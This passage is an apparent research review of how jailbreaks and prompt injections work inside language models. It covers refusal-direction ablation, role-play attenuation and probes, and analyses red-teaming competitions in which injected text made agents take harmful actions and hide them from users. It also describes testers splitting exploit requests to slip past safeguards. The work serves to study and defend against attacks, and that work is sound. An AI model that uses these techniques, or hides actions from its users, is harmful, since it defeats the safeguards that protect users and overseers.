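The models in that study all date from 2024 or earlier, but the finding seems to hold for at least one model with a different basic design. Most language models combine information from different tokens using a mechanism called attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied Falcon-Mamba 7B, which uses a different mechanism. They took the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B and found the matching direction in Falcon-Mamba by rotating one model's activation space onto the other's. Removing that direction raised the share of harmful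 requests that succeeded from 10.5% to 44.0%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, while removing a random direction gave 9.0%.

A single direction is a simplification, and Bosco and Srinivasan describe theirs as the dominant one among several that later researchers have linked to refusal. Finding a direction also does not show what it represents. A signal that rises before refusals could mean that the model has detected harm, or only that its reply will begin with an apology.

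### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They recorded activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the formatting that follows it, just before the reply begins.

At the end of the request, the model's internal activity grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still looked like other harmful requests. Just before the reply, the activity grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request looked like the harmless ones that the model accepted.

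Strengthening either the harm direction or the refusal direction could make models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions meant different things. The researchers therefore added a question to a harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model normally answered no. Its answer changed to yes when they strengthened the harm direction, but generally stayed no when they strengthened the refusal direction. This suggests that the harm direction affects how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction affects how it responds.

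A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected in a comment that a model that answers "no" hasn't refused, because a real refusal would be declining to answer. The research team replied that the refusal direction is named for its effect, and that it may work shallowly, by producing the words models use to refuse. That would fit Qi and colleagues' account of shallow safety training.

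Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harm signal often stayed strong. Their detector, which uses the harm signal, correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model for detecting harmful content, correctly classified 17.8%. Persuasion apparently got Qwen2 to comply even though it still represented the request as harmful, at least in most of these cases.

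### What role play does inside the model

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the same separation in role play. They calculated the average difference in activity between harmful requests and their harmless twins, first for plain requests and then for the role-play versions. To compare the two, they used

strength = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ⟨r, r⟩

where r is the difference for plain requests and δ is the difference under role play. A value of 1 means that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless as strongly as before along the original direction, and 0 means that this distinction has disappeared.

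For AdvBench requests where role play overcame a refusal, the later layers separated harmful from harmless requests with a strength of 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. These ranges cover three models, each averaged over its prompts. For requests that the models still refused under role play, the strength where the reply begins was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. HarmBench gave a similar pattern. So the models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but much less of that distinction reaches the point where they start to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation".

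Part of this result follows from how the models work. They process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the request can't alter the activity at the request or remove the harm signal there. The signal was also fairly weak at the start of the reply even when the model refused, so a weak signal at that point doesn't guarantee a successful jailbreak.

The edits are better evidence. The researchers measured the average change each part of the prompt made to the model's activity at the start of the reply, then pushed the activity in the opposite direction. They tested the edits on AdvBench requests they hadn't used to design them, although most of those requests had appeared in earlier analyses. The figures are percentage-point changes in harmful compliance.

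| Effect reversed | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the scenario to the instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Adding the instructions to the scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Adding the persona to both | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

This agrees with the experiment on the text. Reversing the changes from the scenario or the instructions reduced harmful compliance on every model, while reversing the change from the persona did little except on Gemma.

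However, reversing the scenario's effect also raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 for Gemma, which then refused almost everything. The edit therefore does more than restore a model's ability to act on harm it has recognised.

Further tests on Llama suggested that the scenario and the instructions act through different parts of the network. With the security-exercise prompt, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points when the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads (components that bring in information from other tokens) in one layer. They thought these heads might track whether the model is told to act out a scenario or to analyse it. But changing the wording of the instruction to analyse also changed the results, so this explanation is unproven.

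### Suppressing a persona signal

Bosco and Srinivasan tried removing the effect of a role-play jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba. They found the direction that the role-play prompt added to the model's activity on harmful requests and called it the persona direction. It was distinct from the refusal direction and partly opposite to it. They then suppressed the persona direction, strengthened the refusal direction, or did both.

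| Edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Persona suppressed | 79.5% |
| Refusal strengthened | 38.0% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona direction lowered the attack success rate by only 2 points. If that direction accounted for the prompt's whole effect, the rate should have fallen close to the 10.5% measured for plain harmful requests. Once refusal was stronger, suppressing the persona removed another 20.5 points. The persona's importance depended on what else was present, as it did in the text of role-play prompts.

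When the researchers strengthened refusal alone, many replies opened with a disclaimer, but some then drifted back to the harmful answer. Bosco and Srinivasan think the persona, which is still in the prompt, pulls the reply back as the model writes. If they are right, strengthening refusal changes how the reply begins, and suppressing the persona helps the refusal last.

Despite the direction's name, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personas. The role-play prompt also changed the length, tone and instructions, any of which could have contributed to the direction. The combined edit didn't transfer to RWKV-6 or Zamba2, two models with other unusual designs. On Mistral 7B, which has the usual design, it reduced the success rate only from 86% to 51%. In another test on Mistral, strengthening refusal alone raised the success rate of role play from 63.5% to 78.0%.

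### Can a probe recognise a new attack?

If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a probe trained to predict the success of some attacks should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 35 attack methods, each applied to 300 harmful requests. Their total of 10,800 jailbreak attempts includes the 300 plain requests, which they counted as a 36th version.

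They sent the prompts to five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses. Their main probes used the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers, before the model had written anything. They balanced the data so that half the examples were successes, then trained the probes on 80% of it and tested them on the rest.

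The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two when tested on attack methods they had trained on. The researchers then left out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn, training on the other nine and testing on the one left out. Accuracy on the left-out attack was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, a Mistral model without explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks depend on different features of the prompt.

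The good results on known attacks may come partly from probes identifying which attack was used and predicting from its usual success rate, rather than detecting why it worked. Success rates varied widely between attacks. On Ministral, half the methods succeeded no more than about 26% of the time, while the best succeeded more than 90% of the time. A probe that relied on these rates would fail on a new attack even if all the attacks weakened the same refusal signal. A useful control would compare the probe's accuracy with that of a classifier given only the attack's name.

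The HarmBench classifier, which judged the replies, could also have made the attacks look more different than they are. If it makes one kind of mistake on encoded replies and another on role play, a probe will learn those mistakes along with the real pattern, and they won't help it predict whether a different attack succeeds.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to edit the models' activity, and the results suggest that the probes had learned more than how to tell which attack was used. Moving the activity towards what a probe classed as success made plain harmful requests succeed more often, nearly doubling the usual rate where the effect was largest, and moving it the other way reduced the rate. The most effective edits used probes that could capture more complicated patterns than a weighted sum. The researchers accept that a universal feature might still exist in a form that their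 probes couldn't detect.

### Evidence for shared features

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more in common between attacks. They measured the strength of a harmfulness direction at the end of the prompt, with and without different jailbreaks. On most of their models, successful jailbreaks of several types significantly reduced it. The reduction was largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT 7B. Both models are now several generations old.

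This seems to conflict with the finding that role play leaves recognition of harm mostly intact, but the measurements may be of different things. Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness direction by showing that it could make a model refuse harmless questions. Zhao's team later showed that either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can do that, so some of what Ball's team measured as a loss of harm recognition could have been a loss of refusal.

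In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals separately for three attacks. A well-known persona prompt lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. An attack in which a second model rewrites the request lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal was still active. An attack that hides the request in computer code lowered both, so that the prompt looked much like a harmless one.

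Each pattern makes some sense given how the attack works. Rewriting can make a request seem more innocent, and code can hide its meaning, while a persona prompt usually leaves the request easy to recognize. For the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals became strong again once the model was writing its reply. Chua and colleagues argue that it was then too late for the model to change course, which again fits Qi and colleagues' account.

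The results rule out the simplest shared mechanism, in which every attack hides the harm from the model, and they make it doubtful that every attack lowers the refusal signal before the reply begins. Attacks may still share a mechanism in a looser sense, if they all interfere with refusal but at different stages.

### What would settle the question

A direct test would measure the refusal signal s just before the reply and ask whether knowing the attack still helps to predict the outcome. If all attacks work through that signal, then

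P(success | s, attack) = P(success | s)

If the refusal signal alone determines success, two prompts with equally weak signals should succeed equally often, even if one uses a persona and the other a cipher. If the cipher does much better or worse, something else must matter. The experimenter should fix the direction used to measure the signal in advance from plain requests, so that it doesn't also reflect which attack is present. Having people label the responses would reduce the problem with the judge.

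An experimenter should then edit the signal. An edit designed on persona prompts might also restore refusal for encodings, persuasion and gibberish strings. That would be strong evidence that these attacks share a step, provided that a random edit of the same size did much less and the model still answered harmless requests. If the edit worked only on persona prompts, the attacks would have to differ in some important way.

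The test should also include several attacks of each kind, because one persona prompt can't represent them all. If persona attacks caused similar changes inside a model, and encoding attacks shared a different set of changes, red-teamers' categories would correspond to differences in how attacks work. But if the changes caused by two persona prompts differed as much as those caused by a persona prompt and a cipher, the label "persona attack" would describe how an attack was written but explain little about why it succeeded.

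## What large red-teaming studies show about strategies, attackers and models

Most jailbreak experiments use a few attacks that the researchers chose. In public competitions, hundreds of people attack the same models however they like, for prize money. The organisers record every attempt, including the failures that red-teamers working alone rarely record. Those records can show whether the strategy, the attacker or the model best predicts an attack's success.

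### A competition with 464 attackers

The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, not counting exact duplicates, on 13 models from nine companies. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

The task was prompt injection. In each of 41 scenarios, a model worked as an agent for a user, and the entrant could plant text in something the agent would read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In most scenarios, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action without revealing it in the reply to the user. In one, the entrant had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. Entrants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they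 needed, which is more than a real attacker would usually know.

The success rate depended heavily on the target model. It was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final results, at least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. These results exclude four scenarios from a pilot round.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a difficult science test was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues think how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are.

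Part of the gap between Gemini and Opus comes from the rule about concealment. Roughly,

success rate = P(harmful action) × P(concealed | harmful action)

Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those, so it did both in 8.5% of attempts. Opus 4.5 met the criteria in only about 24% of the attempts where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of all attempts. Gemini therefore took the action about eight times as often as Opus 4.5, whether or not it met the concealment criteria.

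The comparison between models is fairly sound for a contest, because Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each entrant, and most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. All 13 models are at least a year old, so the rates themselves are out of date.

### Success by strategy

The researchers had a language model describe the strategies in every submission. They grouped more than 150,000 descriptions by similarity and reduced the groups to 27 strategies. They then labelled every attempt with its strategies, about four on average.

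The table lists 18 of the 27 strategies. The other nine had success rates between 3.0% and 3.8%. Dziemian and colleagues did not sort the strategies by theory, so the second column matches them to theories only roughly.

| Strategy | Closest theory | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning steps | Narrative | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Telling the agent not to think critically | Competing objectives | 13,494 | 4.1% |
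| Rewards and threats | Persuasion | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Fake formatting that seems to end one message and start another | None | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Exact wording for the agent's reply | Competing objectives | 28,764 | 3.9% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | Narrative | 9,263 | 3.7% |
| Fake earlier messages | Narrative | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Repeating the instruction | None | 2,297 | 3.5% |
| A supposedly valid reason | Persuasion | 138,511 | 3.5% |
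| Claims that others approve | Persuasion | 15,137 | 3.5% |
| Encoded or hidden text | Mismatched generalization | 24,829 | 3.4% |
| Orders to override the rules | Competing objectives | 50,086 | 3.4% |
| Posing as an authority or the user | Persuasion | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| A new identity for the agent | Persona | 13,783 | 3.3% |
| Urgency | Persuasion | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Redefining words | None | 34,273 | 1.9% |
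| Switching languages | Mismatched generalization | 1,550 | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals | Persuasion | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Success rates are similar across the 27 strategies, with all but three between 3.0% and 4.3%, close to the overall 3.2%. The persuasive strategies cover almost the whole range, from 1.6% to 4.0%, so knowing that an attack uses persuasion hardly helps predict whether it will succeed. The 1.6% figure is also uncertain, because it represents only about 18 successes in 1,152 attempts.

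The labels could explain some of the similarity in success rates. Because each attempt counts towards about four strategies, a success that depended on one of them raises the rates of the others too. If someone adds an urgent tone to a prompt that works for another reason, the attempt counts as a success for urgency too. A label such as "a supposedly valid reason", which covers half of all attempts, will tend to have a rate near the average.

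The best strategies also differed between types of agent. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the top three separately for agents that use software tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, appeared on more than one list.

### Prompt injection is a different task

These figures are weak evidence about jailbreaks, which most of the theories were meant to explain. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that a jailbreaker works against the model's designer, while an outsider who injects instructions works against the user.

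An injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Users often ask agents to mark emails as read, for example, so the agent has no general reason to refuse, and the attack only has to make it mistake an outsider's text for a legitimate instruction. That may be why fake reasoning, fake formatting and fake messages, which all imitate text the agent would normally trust, did relatively well in the competition. Giving the agent a new identity imitates trusted text less directly, so that strategy's 3.3% success rate is weak evidence about whether personas help with jailbreaks.

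Human testers who try to jailbreak a current model may use strategies that are missing from the list. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to write exploits, programs that take advantage of known software flaws. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into smaller requests, each of which Anthropic's policy allows. In four of those sessions they got an exploit, but only by also using a weaker model.

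Those four cases can be explained without any theory of why refusals fail, because the testers never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. When they did reveal the aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

### Betting on a strategy or on a model

One way to compare the value of knowing the strategy with that of knowing the model is to imagine a bet. A red-teamer sees two attempts, learns that exactly one succeeded, and has to say which. If the attempts have success rates p and q, with p the higher, then choosing the first wins with probability

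p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

A coin flip wins half the time. The table applies the formula to the competition's rates.

| What the red-teamer knows | Lower rate | Higher rate | Bets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% | 8.5% | 95% |
| Strategy: worst or best of the 27 | 1.6% | 4.3% | 73% |
| Setting: coding or tool use | 2.5% | 4.8% | 66% |
| Strategy: 24th or best of the 27 | 3.0% | 4.3% | 59% |

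Each row compares extremes, so typical bets would be harder to win. Still, knowing the strategy helps much less than knowing the model. If the three weakest strategies are excluded, someone who had memorised the whole ranking would win at most 59% of the time.

### Why the strategy rates don't measure effects

Even the small differences between strategies may not be due to the strategies. Entrants chose which strategy to use, on which model and in which scenario, and those choices alone can create a difference.

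Suppose two strategies each succeed on 8% of attempts against a weak model and 1% against a strong one. Entrants use strategy A 800 times on the weak model and 200 times on the strong one, and strategy B 200 times on the weak model and 800 times on the strong one.

| | On the weak model | On the strong model | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 64 of 800 | 2 of 200 | 6.6% |
| Strategy B | 16 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 2.4% |

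A appears nearly three times as good as B, which is about the ratio between the best and worst strategies in the competition. Hiding the models' names makes this less likely at the start, but entrants could soon learn which model was easy to fool, and they could switch scenarios freely.

Copying can also distort the success rates of strategies. When someone finds a prompt that works, they can reuse it with small changes, and others may imitate it. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so a prompt with one changed word counts as a new attempt. A single good prompt can therefore raise the success rate of every strategy it contains, and a single bad idea, if repeated, can lower those rates. Dziemian and colleagues point out that some people may have made many attempts that all followed one strategy.

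An analyst could reduce these problems by estimating all the influences together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + strategy + model + scenario + person

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, a is a constant, and each other term is an estimate of how much one factor raises or lowers the odds. In the example above, this model would show no difference between A and B. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, have the full data and could run such an analysis, but it couldn't correct for everything. For instance, people may turn to emotional appeals only after better ideas have failed. To measure the effect of a strategy, the organisers would have to assign strategies at random.

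The organisers' instructions can also change the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using a language model as the attacker. They rewrote the instructions from each of five real red-teaming exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them on five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks.

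Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm led to higher success rates than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm with lower ones. The results for examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers varied only the level of detail. They compared the other features across five existing sets of instructions, which differ in many ways. The study also used a model in place of people, who may respond to instructions differently.

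### A few people make most of the attempts

The top 50 entrants in Gray Swan's competition accounted for about 88% of attempts, of submissions for judging, and of successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 entrants averaged about 79 attempts and 2.5 successes.

Both 150 out of 4,800 and 2.5 out of 79 are about 3%, so the larger number of successes doesn't prove skill. If the same 50 people top all the lists, they succeeded more because they tried more, with no better chance than anyone else on each attempt. That would support the view that persistence matters more than theory. If the lists don't overlap completely, the people with the most successes had a somewhat higher success rate than the rest.

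Equal success rates don't prove equal skill either. Good attackers may have spent more of their time on difficult models, which would lower their rate. And people who succeed early are more likely to keep going, so ability may explain why some entrants made thousands of attempts.

Entrants as a group showed little sign of improving with practice. On each model, total successes rose in a roughly straight line with the number of attempts, whereas rapid learning would have made the line curve upwards. Several lines steepened temporarily between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that someone had found an effective approach and people were reusing it.

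Better evidence of skill comes from prompts that worked in several scenarios. The researchers looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly the same wording and found five that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 came from one person and presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own set of controls. Three of the other four groups also each came from a single person.

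Simulation, game or fiction had a success rate of 3.7%, the same as four other strategies. Thousands of attempts used this strategy, but one person found a version that could be reused across scenarios with minor edits, which the strategy ranking doesn't show. Skill may therefore be less about succeeding more often than about occasionally finding a reusable attack and recognising that it is reusable.

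### Attacks that beat the strongest models

To study transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models in the competition and two others. The table groups the attacks by the model each originally succeeded against.

| Model originally beaten | Attacks | Success when rerun on other models |
|---|---|---|
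| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that had worked on the most robust model also worked on the other models about half the time, while attacks that had worked on a weak model rarely worked on the strongest ones. The models an attack has already worked on therefore predict its success much better than its strategy does. Among the rerun attacks, the three best strategies succeeded about 30% of the time, and fake reasoning, which had ranked first in the competition, succeeded 27% of the time.

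The result is also evidence that luck doesn't explain why some prompts work on several models. A prompt that worked on one model by luck should do no better on a second than an ordinary attempt, which succeeded at most 8.5% of the time on any model. The attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded at least five times as often.

Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* similarly suggests that the most widely effective attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share. This could be right, but the one-way pattern would also appear if all attacks worked the same way and some were just stronger.

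Suppose that one attack in 100 is strong. Strong attacks succeed 50% of the time on a robust model and 80% of the time on a weak one. The other 99 never succeed on the robust model and succeed 8% of the time on the weak one. The overall success rates are then 0.5% and 8.7%, close to those of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attack that beats the robust model is strong, so 80% of them also work on the weak model. But fewer than 5% of the attacks that beat the weak model also work on the robust one, because only 9% of them are strong. Testing attacks on the robust model can therefore identify strong ones, but it doesn't show what makes them strong.

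Two other features of the competition probably exaggerate how well attacks transfer from Opus 4.5 to other models. First, entrants could develop an attack on an easy model and then try it on a harder one, so some of the 44 attacks may have worked on other models before they worked on Opus. Second, attacks on Opus succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios, and those 13 were probably among the easiest for every model.

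An attack that worked on a model once doesn't always work on it again. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks succeeded when rerun, a rate as high as on the weaker models. Anyone who runs an attack only once to test whether it transfers to another model will therefore miss some attacks that work.

The two added models were Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. On Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the non-reasoning Kimi K2, 35% succeeded, compared with 30% on the version that does reason. A company's next model can thus be far less vulnerable to old attacks than its predecessor, though these results don't show how it would fare against new ones.

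### Two earlier contests

Gray Swan's earlier competition, in March and April 2025, was larger. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behavior from 22 models, and 62,000 of the attempts succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The success rate, 3.4%, was almost the same as in the later competition, but the similarity means little because the models and tasks were different.

The published rates for this contest are inconsistent. An article from Gray Swan gives a range of 1.47% to 6.49% for the models, while The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives an average of 12.7%. An average can't lie outside the range, so the two figures must be calculated differently. The higher one may include only the attempts that entrants submitted for judging. In the later competition, that change alone would raise the rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

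The 2025 contest resembled its successor in other ways. Every model failed at least once in every category. Attacks often worked on models other than the one they were made for. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou puts the transfer rate at 15% to 50%. One of the contestants who tied for the most successful attacks found 924 different ones, about 1.5% of the total, and now works for Gray Swan as a red-teamer.

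Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 people to test defences instead of models. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. In the contest, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

Two of the defences add wording to the prompt. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Older attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but entrants found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. An automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

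An attack's record is therefore useful for predicting how the same text will do on another model, but much less useful for predicting how well an attacker will do if they can rewrite the text after each failure. The researchers also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defences that rely on extra wording. The attackers needed new prompts, but they apparently didn't need a new theory of the model. However, the 500 people succeeded in every scenario as a group, and most individuals may have failed in most scenarios.

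### The 2026 rounds and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has continued the injection competition. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Some results have become public through a benchmark that Gray Swan builds from the attacks that transfer best.

Models seem to score worse when a benchmark adds newer attacks. Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases on the benchmark from the first quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 4.8% when Gray Swan added attacks and scenarios from the second quarter. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase. On the newer version, the figure was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-scoring model from another company.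 Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

Models targeted in a competition tend to do worse on the benchmark made from it, because entrants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore no longer reports results for its own models that were recent targets. If those results were included, a red-teamer using the benchmark to find the weakest model could choose the one that people had attacked the most.

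A change of attacker can matter more than a change of model. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and a stronger version of Shade then did the same. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before they act, without Anthropic's safeguards against injection.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
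| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst. The success rate of attacks on it rose 34-fold, twice the ratio between the most and least vulnerable models in the 2025 competition. So knowing the model is the best guide to attack success only when the attackers are roughly the same. Anthropic considers the test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test.

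It is unclear which model some of these rates describe, because Anthropic's system can pass a request from one of the newer models to an older one, Opus 4.8, when a safety filter flags it. All the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 tests came from requests that Opus 4.8 had answered. The older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 was 0.56% in Anthropic's previous system card, before the tests included these handovers.

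### Asking red-teamers to predict

The competition data record what entrants tried, but not what they expected to happen. The closest thing to a prediction is the decision to submit an attempt for judgment, which entrants could make after reading the agent's reply. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts, and only 12.8% of those passed. Entrants apparently found it hard to recognise a success even after reading the reply, although there may have been no penalty for submitting a doubtful attempt.

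Organisers could collect real forecasts by asking each entrant for a probability before running the attack. A standard way to score them is the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the forecast for attempt i, and oᵢ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. But with a success rate of 3.2%, someone who always forecasts 3.2% gets a score of 0.031, which looks excellent and requires no knowledge of any attack. Forecasters would have to beat that number, and not merely come close to zero.

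A clearer test would ask red-teamers to predict which of two attacks will do better. The experimenter would draw random pairs from a competition's records, including failed attacks, with both attacks in a pair aimed at the same model in the same scenario. After the red-teamers had made their predictions, the experimenter would run each attack again perhaps 20 times, since even a good attack can fail half the time. About 200 pairs would be enough to distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing.

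The red-teamers' choices should also be compared with simple rules, such as picking the attack that has beaten the more robust model, or the one whose strategy has the higher average. If experts predict no better than the first rule, their knowledge of how models work adds little to the attack's record. That rule can't be applied to new prompts, which have no record, so the theories would be most likely to help there.

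An experimenter could test the theories, and not just the people who hold them, by recruiting newcomers and teaching each group a different theory. One group would learn to look for personas, another for persuasion, and another for inputs that safety training might have missed, while a control group would see only examples of successes and failures. Random assignment would prevent the most talented red-teamers from all choosing the same theory. The experiment would need separate sets of jailbreaks and injections, because a theory that helps people predict which jailbreaks succeed may be useless for injections, and vice versa.
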